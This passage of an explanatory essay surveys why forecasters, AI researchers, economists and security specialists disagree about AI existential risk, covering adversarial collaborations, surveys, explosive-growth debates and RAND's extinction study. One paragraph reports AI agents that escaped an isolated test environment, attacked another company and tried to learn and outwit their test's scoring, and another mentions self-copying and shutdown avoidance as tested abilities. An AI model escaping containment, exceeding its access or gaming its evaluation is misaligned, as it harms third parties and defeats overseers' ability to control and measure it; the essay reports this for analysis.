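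These people had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk and already thought disaster as likely as not, so they were not outside experts who needed convincing. It is also unclear why the well informed changed their views less. They may have absorbed the arguments long ago, or their opinions may have been too settled for any talk to change.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most demanding test took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants had only this one subject to argue about, unlike in the Institute's earlier tournament.

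Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

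The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The figures people usually quote from this study, 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the sceptics, are the final medians. The groups began at 25 percent and 0.10 percent. Each therefore moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting figure, but for the sceptics that was 0.02 percentage points. Many participants also said that the arguments they heard during the project didn't cause whatever change they had made.

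This result is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with the arguments. The sceptics had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, more than twice as long as their opponents, and the Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, accordingly describes the project in its subtitle as an exploration of the limits of the method.

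But the study is a limited test of experts, because only two of the eleven sceptics were specialists. It mostly shows how good generalist forecasters respond. The Institute also recruited people because they disagreed strongly. Anyone the arguments had already persuaded would have been a candidate for the concerned group, and undecided people, who might have changed their views more, were unlikely to be chosen for either group.

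People disagree about how badly the stalemate reflects on each side. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, this is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The reader added that superforecasters lose little by admitting they were wrong, whereas people who work on AI risk would have to give up the belief that their work is among the most important in history.

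Another reader thought the debate was lopsided for a different reason. Nothing like a superhuman AI has ever existed, so a sceptic can simply point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen. On this view, the concerned side relies on arguments with many steps because its position requires them. That seems to explain why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

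Experts can be stubborn about other topics too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations on various topics whether anybody had changed their mind. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The sample was small and included only people who had finished their collaborations, so it probably leaves out the worst quarrels. The scholars most often came away with a better understanding of the problem and no clear winner.

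### What it would take to change their minds

The participants in the AI project did make progress on the narrower task of finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They concentrated on cruxes that would be resolved by 2030.

One of the questions most likely to change participants' minds was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theory but said that real demonstrations of these abilities would worry them. A negative answer would reassure the concerned participants, because AI would have advanced for years without these abilities becoming apparent.

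The Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of its top cruxes would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by an expected 1.2 percentage points or so out of 22.7, or 5 percent. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a figure arises. Ana is concerned about AI, Ben is a sceptic, and both are waiting for the answer to a yes-or-no question about dangerous abilities.

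| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Ben | 30% | 0.12% | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| Gap (percentage points) | | 19.88 | 24.67 | 14.97 |

To be consistent, Ana's present estimate must equal the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is: 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 15 = 20. For Ben, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.12. If Ana expected to be more worried on average after hearing the answer, she should already be more worried.

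A "yes" would widen the gap between Ana and Ben, because Ana would move more percentage points than Ben, while a "no" would narrow it. To average the two outcomes, we use 40 percent as the probability of "yes", which is the midpoint between their views. The expected gap is then 0.4 × 24.67 + 0.6 × 14.97 = 18.85 points, which is 1.03 points, or about 5 percent, smaller than the present gap.

The expected gap shrinks only because Ana and Ben disagree about how the question will turn out. If both gave "yes" a 40 percent chance, and adjusted their other numbers to stay consistent, the expected gap would be the same as it is today. A good crux therefore has to matter to both people and have an answer they predict differently, and it is hard for one question to meet both conditions. The Institute similarly argues that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, because if such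 a question existed, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Measuring the gap in percentage points also hides how much Ben would change his mind. A "yes" would nearly triple his estimate but barely affect the gap. The Institute also measured how informative the questions would be to each person separately. For at least half of the people in each group, it found a question at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

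The two sides mostly had different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by actual AI systems. An impressive result in alignment research might therefore do little to change a sceptic's mind. Popular topics of debate, including AI's effects on the economy over the next few years and its progress on many particular skills, were weak cruxes for both groups.

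One strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. It can be reasonable to follow one's peers, since they may have noticed something one has missed. But sceptics and risk researchers whose peers mostly share their views may wait a long time to see those peers change their minds.

The sceptics have since got something close to what they asked for. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, mainly to learn how the test was scored and outwit it. The AI systems did harm that nobody had asked for, but the incident doesn't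 show that they can copy themselves and resist shutdown, so it doesn't settle the METR question. A sceptic could reasonably think the agents were trying too hard to pass a test.

### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The concerned participants gave a median 40 percent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

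This question had a much later deadline than the original, and it counted a large fall in population or very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics may have raised their estimate because the question covered a longer period, because the added outcomes seemed more likely to them than extinction, or both. The medians alone aren't enough to tell which. But people who give such outcomes a 30 percent chance can hardly think the subject is science fiction, and many of the sceptics described even their much lower estimates for this century as worryingly high.

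Part of the disagreement seems to be about speed. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics put a 90 percent chance on AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

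The sceptics gave some reasons for those extra four centuries. They said an AI might need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe damage, and that even a system that could do most intellectual work might leave a long tail of tasks to people. The Institute thinks these reasons only partly explain the delay.

It identified several other disagreements, on steps 3 to 5: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents, and thought a more intelligent newcomer would be just as bad for us.

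These disagreements are not about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from very different material, the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The speakers mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about what matters morally.

### What AI researchers think now

Most of the sceptics in that project were generalists. The largest source on AI scientists' opinions is a series of surveys by AI Impacts. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth survey, which the researchers answered in December 2024.

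In the best-known question, respondents estimate the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports a mean of 18.3 percent and a median of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

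Opinion probably shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2 percent in 2023. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

These researchers disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less, and concludes that an outsider has no consensus to defer to. Some in that quarter still gave estimates more than twice the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, though the superforecasters were estimating the risk of extinction alone.

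Critics have disputed what such surveys can show. The 2023 results led to news reports that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey. The news reports overstated the result, because the question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, and she partly blames the brief description she published with the 2022 results.

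Sampling is one reason to doubt the figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and kept 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. They could also be too low. Leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field's potential.

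About 760 researchers with papers at leading venues replied that an outcome as bad as extinction had at least a 10 percent chance. They are too many to dismiss as a fringe, but they are only about 4 percent of those invited, and we don't know the views of the 90 percent who did not reply.

The effect of wording is more troubling. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead about the automation of every occupation, the year was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. In 2023 the difference was 69 years. Researchers who give such different answers to such similar questions may not have firm views about either, and they have had even less practice at estimating the chance of extinction.

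The wording of a question also affects how prominent extinction seems. In a different study, which Portfolio mentions, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. The two results are compatible because a person can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster in some distant decade and still worry more about deepfakes this year. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

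In the surveys, the expected date for machines that could do every task better than people moved by just two years between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059, despite plenty of argument about AI risk in that period. It moved by another twelve in the following year, when ChatGPT came out. Arguments may have helped researchers interpret what they saw, but the timing suggests that seeing a working system persuaded them of more than the books had. That fits what the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said about themselves, although someone who comes to accept step 1 may still reject the later steps.

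The AI Impacts survey's answers date from 2024, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026. A smaller poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, gives a hint. In the first days of October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers. About 30 percent found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Still, almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and most saw the greatest dangers in how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society.

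Nearly 40 percent of respondents to the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, probably the same one, favoured either slowing or stopping development. In the AI Impacts survey, only 34 percent had preferred a slower pace for the next five years, and as many had preferred a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted after the summer's incidents. But Cybernews questioned far fewer people, chose them differently and asked a different question, so we can't measure any shift by comparing the two polls.

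## Economists on explosive growth

Many economists accept that machines may soon do much of the work people do now, but still expect the economy to grow only a little faster than it does today. AI researchers raise different doubts. If the economists are right, AI will spread slowly enough to give governments decades to respond, and it is harder to see how humanity could permanently lose control.

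World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Explosive growth means about 30 percent a year or more, doubling output every two or three years. Growth that fast would probably require machines that could replace people in most jobs, including scientific research. A good economic argument against it might therefore also count against step 1, that AI will outplan people. Explosive growth would also make step 5, the permanent loss of control, more plausible, because a power-seeking system could take over automated laboratories and factories, and people would have only a few years to learn from the first accidents.

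Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith wrote his report, defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. She put the chance of it by 2100 at about 80 percent. Her forecast was wrong if growth was bound to stay near 3 percent, so the foundation wanted to know whether economics ruled out such fast growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, her colleague Tom Davidson (2021) concluded that economists had no good grounds for ruling it out. He also sent drafts to several economists and published signed reviews.

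### Davidson's case

Economic growth has sped up before. By Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early data are poor, but growth was certainly much slower in the distant past. Davidson thinks it would be strange to rule out another tenfold rise in the growth rate when nobody fully understands the earlier ones.

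A feedback loop between people and ideas may explain those rises. Davidson (2021) illustrates the loop with a toy example in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, in which every hundred new ideas, such as better farming techniques, allow the population to double. A small population might take 3,000 years to come up with the first hundred ideas. The larger population then takes 1,000 years to come up with the next hundred, and its descendants take 300. The loop broke around 1880 because people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth in those countries has been roughly steady since. AI that could do research as well as people might restore the loop, since new ideas would pay for more computers, which would run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

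Standard models of modern growth also imply explosive growth if machines can fully replace workers. A billion new laptops would make the world more productive, but the tenth billion would add very little, because there would be nobody left to use them. If we could also build machines to do the users' work, this limit would disappear.

Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He multiplied a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of over one in three that explosive growth follows. He also saw at least a 25 percent chance that growth slows until the economy doubles only every 50 years or so. The economists who disagreed with this modest claim mostly disputed whether 10 percent was too high.

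In an earlier survey, participants were 90 percent sure that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. Davidson gave this limited weight because nobody had asked them about explosive growth or reminded them of economic history before 1900, and they rated their own expertise in the subject at an average of 6 out of 10.

### What the reviewers accepted and rejected

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, praised the report's balance and its account of feedback loops. He agreed that growth had accelerated enormously in the nineteenth century. He still thought 30 percent growth was very unlikely, but he declined to give a probability.

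He distrusted the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it had done so before. Growth has risen tenfold if the ancient rate was 0.3 percent a year, a hundredfold if it was 0.03 percent, and by an infinite ratio if it was zero. All of these rates are close to zero, so in each case growth rose by about three percentage points. Another tenfold rise, from 3 to 30 percent, would add 27 points, and growth has never risen by anything close to that. Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive to the estimate of ancient growth, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way, since growth had only ever risen by a fraction of a point.

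Jones also tried to imagine what 30 percent annual growth would involve. Over 25 years it would make people about 700 times richer, which he rounded to a thousand. By comparison, Americans today have about a hundred times the income needed to avoid starvation. The world would need to replace its airports, factories and much else very quickly. Pilots and aeroplane owners would fight to stop it, as workers already fight much slower changes. Most people also live in countries that haven't managed to adopt existing technology.

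Davidson answered that some very large gains would need little construction. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. AI could provide as much expert medical advice or teaching as anyone wanted, and could talk a novice through a plumbing repair. He agreed that political resistance might cause long delays, but thought that if a single region allowed automation, it would outgrow the others until they copied it.

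Jones pointed out that much of this was about poor countries catching up with rich ones. They have failed to largely because of problems such as corruption, insecure property rights and civil war, and he had seen no argument that AI would solve those. But he allowed that 30 percent growth seemed more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a century. This concession is important for the risk argument because ten years at 30 percent would make the economy almost 14 times larger. An AI system that needed robots and factories to take over could have them by then, even if growth collapsed afterward.

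Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, was more sympathetic in *Comments on GWP Growth*. He agreed that accelerating growth deserved to be taken seriously over periods that matter to people now alive, but thought Davidson relied too much on extending historical curves. Organisms stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew rapidly to the size of dinosaurs, and extending that curve would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon.

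Davidson has since acknowledged, in reply to a critic on an effective altruist forum, that two reviewers thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but he objected that the critic had made the reviews sound more hostile than they were. His objection seems fair, because the reviewers mostly accepted that his models would produce explosive growth if machines could do everything, though they doubted that machines would do everything.

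### What remains after automation

The doubt about explosive growth depends on bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that limit a whole process however fast the rest of it becomes. Jones describes a farmer in Illinois who used a single combine harvester to bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Agriculture once made up half of the American economy and now makes up a couple of percent, because food became so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease. As we get better at making some things, the things we are still bad at making come to account for most of the economy.

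The economist Dietrich Vollrath, another of Davidson's reviewers, traced this to what people want. A reader quotes him in the comments on *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People like both shoes and live concerts, so when shoes become almost free, they spend the savings on concerts instead of buying ten thousand pairs. Economic growth then depends on how fast concerts improve. Vollrath therefore put the chance of explosive growth in output close to zero, but the chance of explosive growth in productivity at about 20 percent.

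A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Imagine an economy made up of many equally important tasks. AI takes over a share of them, *a*, and multiplies what they produce by *A*, while the other tasks go on as before. If output was 1 to begin with, it becomes:

Y = 1 / (a/A + 1 − a)

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and a surplus of one is useless without the other. Above one, a large enough surplus can make up for any shortage, so no task is a bottleneck forever. At 0.5, the tasks complement each other fairly strongly.

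Suppose AI makes the tasks it automates a thousand times more productive. If it has automated half of all tasks, output is 1 / (0.0005 + 0.5), or only about twice its original level. The automated tasks, which used to account for half of all spending, now account for 0.1 percent. If it has automated 99 percent of tasks, output is 1 / (0.00099 + 0.01), or about 91 times its original level.

The formula also keeps every other input fixed, so the people whose jobs AI has taken do nothing. They would probably look for work in the remaining tasks. If they spread out evenly and are as good at the new jobs as the people already there, 1 − a in the formula becomes (1 − a)², and output rises much further:

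| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 92 |
| 99% | 91 | 917 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At explosive growth rates, doubling output would take less than three years, and a 91-fold rise would take about 17. Two economists who agree about how good AI will be at the tasks it performs can therefore disagree sharply about growth, because one expects AI to leave half of the economy to people and the other expects it to leave 1 percent.

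The elasticity matters too. Jones calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income would rise by only 50 percent, while Davidson, using an elasticity of two-thirds, found that output would quadruple. Jones didn't state his elasticity, but it would have to be about 0.37 to give his answer if workers are idle, as in the first column of the table.

Jones doubted that AI would automate everything, and thought that even full automation wouldn't be enough for explosive growth. Self-driving cars don't need drivers, but doubling the number of cars doesn't get anyone across town sooner and may cause a traffic jam. To grow at 30 percent a year, the world would have to keep inventing faster ways to travel. Research has bottlenecks too. An AI scientist that needs a larger particle collider to test its theories will have to wait for someone to build one.

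The best reply in the LessWrong comments is that this argument would have wrongly ruled out growth that later happened. Someone in a farming society could have said that 3 percent growth was impossible because some essential activity would hold it back, yet growth reached 3 percent. So critics need to say which activity will be the bottleneck and how slowly it will improve. The same commenter imagines a world with 100,000 times as many workers who consume nothing and need no offices. They could work on every sector at once, including the slow ones, and the economy would presumably grow very fast.

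### What the models leave out

Economists who build growth models disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, with people who think world growth could exceed 30 percent a year. They report that AI makes growth surge more easily than expected in GATE, their model at the research institute Epoch AI, and that the results support much larger investments.

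This may not answer the bottleneck argument. The reader who quoted Vollrath objects that GATE has, in effect, only one consumer good, which all the tasks help to make. People in the model can't have enough shoes and start wanting concerts, so it leaves out the effect that Vollrath thinks will end the boom. Growth modellers can defend this as a simplification, but it is an awkward one when critics say the omitted effect matters most.

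The historical record so far supports the critics. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, points out that electricity, chemistry and computers all transformed daily life, but American growth stayed near 2 percent a year for more than a century. In the debate, Tamay Besiroglu, who studies AI and growth, gave explosive growth a chance of about 65 percent. The economist Matt Clancy, the sceptic, gave it 10 to 20 percent, which is still no lower than Davidson's minimum.

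### Growth under rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues), a survey published in March 2026, gives a better idea of what economists in general expect. It collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and participants spent an average of about eight hours on it.

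They considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can complete almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

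The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent. They then forecast how fast American GDP, the country's yearly output, would grow if it happened. These are the medians for 2045 to 2049, long after the machines have arrived:

| | Growth on their overall view | Growth after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% |
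| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economist who held the median growth forecasts, both overall and under rapid AI progress, would raise her overall forecast by only about one percentage point if she became certain of rapid progress. That would still increase annual US output in 2050 by a quarter, from $43.7 trillion to $54.7 trillion, but the US grew that fast in the 1990s.

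Tom Cunningham, who compiled other people's estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues could check this because each participant had estimated both the probability of each scenario and the growth expected in it. They found that most of the disagreement about the long run was over how very capable AI would affect the economy, with much less over how soon it would arrive. Better demonstrations of AI, such as a machine writing an excellent novel, may therefore do little to change economists' growth forecasts.

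The economists gave reasons similar to Jones's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they mentioned sectors where human labour would remain a bottleneck, the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. They also expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset some of the gains. A few said existential risk might make their forecasts wrong.

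The economists were far from certain. The median economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth after rapid progress would fall between 1 and 7 percent. The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group the organisers had picked for their fame, such as Nobel laureates. The organisers reweighted the answers for experience and continent, but they couldn't correct for differences of opinion between people who replied and people who didn't.

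The survey is also hard to read as a rejection of explosive growth because its rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at most tasks rather than all of them. The formula above shows how much growth depends on that difference. Someone who expects people to keep a tenth of the work has good reason to forecast modest growth, while a risk researcher who expects them to keep none of it has a more capable AI in mind. Still, the scenario assumes so much progress in AI that a failure to imagine progress can't explain the economists' answers.

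### How slowly inventions spread

The delay that economists mentioned is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who rely heavily on the economic history of technology. They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations learn to use those products. Better models speed up invention, but diffusion depends on people, contracts, laws and habits, which change much more slowly.

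Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric motor. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to take about as long, especially where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals.

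They apply this to existential risk as well. Companies usually try out a system on unimportant work first, so bad behavior should show up while the system can still do little harm. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which an AI has only if people let it act in the world, and they expect much of human work to consist of supervising machines. These arguments challenge steps 4 and 5 more than step 1.

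Carlsmith replied to a similar objection that the most worrying systems would behave well during the trial. AI can also spread faster than electricity did, since a company can distribute a program over the internet in an afternoon. But adoption requires decisions that take longer than installation and that a better system can't settle. For example, a hospital that has bought an excellent diagnostic system must still decide who is liable for its errors.

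### Interest rates

Investors have money at stake when they forecast growth, and interest rates reflect some of their expectations. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument they first published in 2023. (Halperin later worked on the survey with Karger.) People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have even less. In either case they will lend money only at a high rate. A simplified version of the textbook equation is:

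r = ρ + γg + δ

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their own spending, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent and *γ* is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent. If growth is instead 30 percent, the interest rate is 31 percent.

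Long-term rates were far lower than that. When the argument first appeared, 30-year loans to the American government paid less than 2 percent a year above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that financial markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or otherwise, within the next few decades.

The equation is much less informative about the levels of risk that most researchers report. Ord's one in ten estimate for AI, spread evenly over 75 years or so, adds only about 0.14 percentage points to the interest rate, which is too little to distinguish from everything else that moves bond prices. So low interest rates are evidence against explosive growth or a very high chance of extinction soon, but almost no evidence against a 10 percent chance this century.

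Markets can also be wrong about something unprecedented, and an investor who expects extinction can't profit from being right once it happens. She can still profit by betting against bonds if other investors become frightened first, because bond prices would fall, but she might have to wait a long time. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down.

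Investment in AI looks more like an ordinary boom, though a very large one. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that this investment will rise from 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028, which is within the range of earlier waves of investment in new technology. The column begins with p(doom), the chance that AI leads to extinction, but soon turns to risks it describes as ones few people can safely ignore, such as overpriced shares. In the financial press, "AI risk" usually refers to risks of this second kind.

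### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained in 2023 that risk researchers had discussed the end of the world for about 20 years without producing a formal model of it. Climate scientists have models that others can examine and test against data. He wanted risk researchers to build similar models and submit them to academic journals.

Cowen's request for a formal model is reasonable from an economist, and Davidson had met part of it. Growth models are formal, and reviewers could dispute a single number in them, as Jones did with his 50 percent. But these models only cover the growth of output. Whether an AI with bad goals would seek power, and whether people would regain control, are questions of strategy and psychology, and nobody has decades of measurements to fit a model to. Carlsmith clearly lists what has to happen, but he chose the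 probabilities by judgement, so writing his premises as equations wouldn't have made those probabilities any more reliable. Cowen could fairly reply that he is objecting to this reliance on judgement.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford who commented on Davidson's report, has built formal models that include extinction. (He is not Benjamin Jones, with whom he has written about AI.) In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains, and Jones asks how long it should run.

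At the start, people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. This multiple rises as they get richer, because they value life more relative to further consumption. They should stop running the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction, which is 10 percent / 1 percent = 10. If every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, however rich people already are, the multiple rises by 0.1 a year. They therefore run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction over that time.

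That answer depends heavily on how much people value getting richer. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that *γ* in the earlier equation is 2 instead of 1, the multiple reaches 10 after about four and a half years and the accepted risk is 4 percent. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still disagree about whether to build it. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would cure diseases, since they would then be weighing the lives it could save against the lives it could end.

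His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending at least 5 percent of GDP a year if the spending removed the risk. Even allowing that much of the money might be wasted, Jones finds that spending more than 1 percent of GDP is justified under a wide range of assumptions.

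Jones's calculation supports step 7, that preventing the catastrophe deserves priority, without appealing to longtermism, because it counts only people alive today. It does not support steps 1 to 6. Jones takes the chance of extinction from outside his model, so an economist who thinks such figures are worthless will find the result worthless too, and one who thinks the right figure is a thousand times smaller will get a tiny answer from the same equations.

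### Whether slow growth would refute the risk

If the economists are right and growth never exceeds 4 percent, whether risk researchers should stop worrying depends on why growth stayed low. If AI failed to become good at science, business and planning, then step 1 was false and the argument fails. But several of the reasons economists give for slow growth would still allow a very capable machine to exist.

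In an example also quoted in the LessWrong comments, Vollrath imagines that AI makes farmland ten times more productive. Farmers could grow ten times as much food, or grow the same amount on a tenth of the land and leave the rest to nature. If they choose the second, agricultural output doesn't grow, despite the extraordinary technology.

Korinek points out that GDP counts what people consume and the equipment that helps produce it, but leaves out most of the energy and maintenance that AI systems use, because these count as intermediate steps. He imagines two islands, one of people and one of AIs. The people sell oil and receive marvellous services in return, but those services are only a small part of what they consume, and their energy bills keep rising. Human GDP grows modestly while technology on the other island doubles in power every year. Davidson had asked Korinek about growth as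 a reviewer, and Korinek wrote that this was one of the central scenarios for him personally.

Regulation could have a similar effect. Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public sector unions to try to keep AI out of their workplaces. If they succeed, growth will be slow. The systems inside laboratories might still keep improving, and governments that judged AI by its effect on the economy would underestimate them.

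Slow growth would still make some disasters less likely. There would be fewer of the robots and automated factories that machines would need to physically replace people, and more time to discover faults while AI systems are weak. Sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave low estimates of the risk this century partly because they also expected slow change. Slow growth would offer less protection against an AI that could do great harm with skills it already had, such as breaking into computers or designing a virus, because such an AI wouldn't need to transform the economy first.

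## Security specialists on how AI could kill everyone

Security specialists study this kind of harm, and many doubt that it could end in human extinction. They want to know what an AI would have to do to kill every person on Earth. RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a RAND physical scientist who assesses the security risks of new technologies, proposed the project and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

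### RAND's three scenarios

Vermeer and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, thought forecasts of the probability of extinction were of little use to policymakers. They instead tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would have disproved it. They thought the hypothesis was true because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

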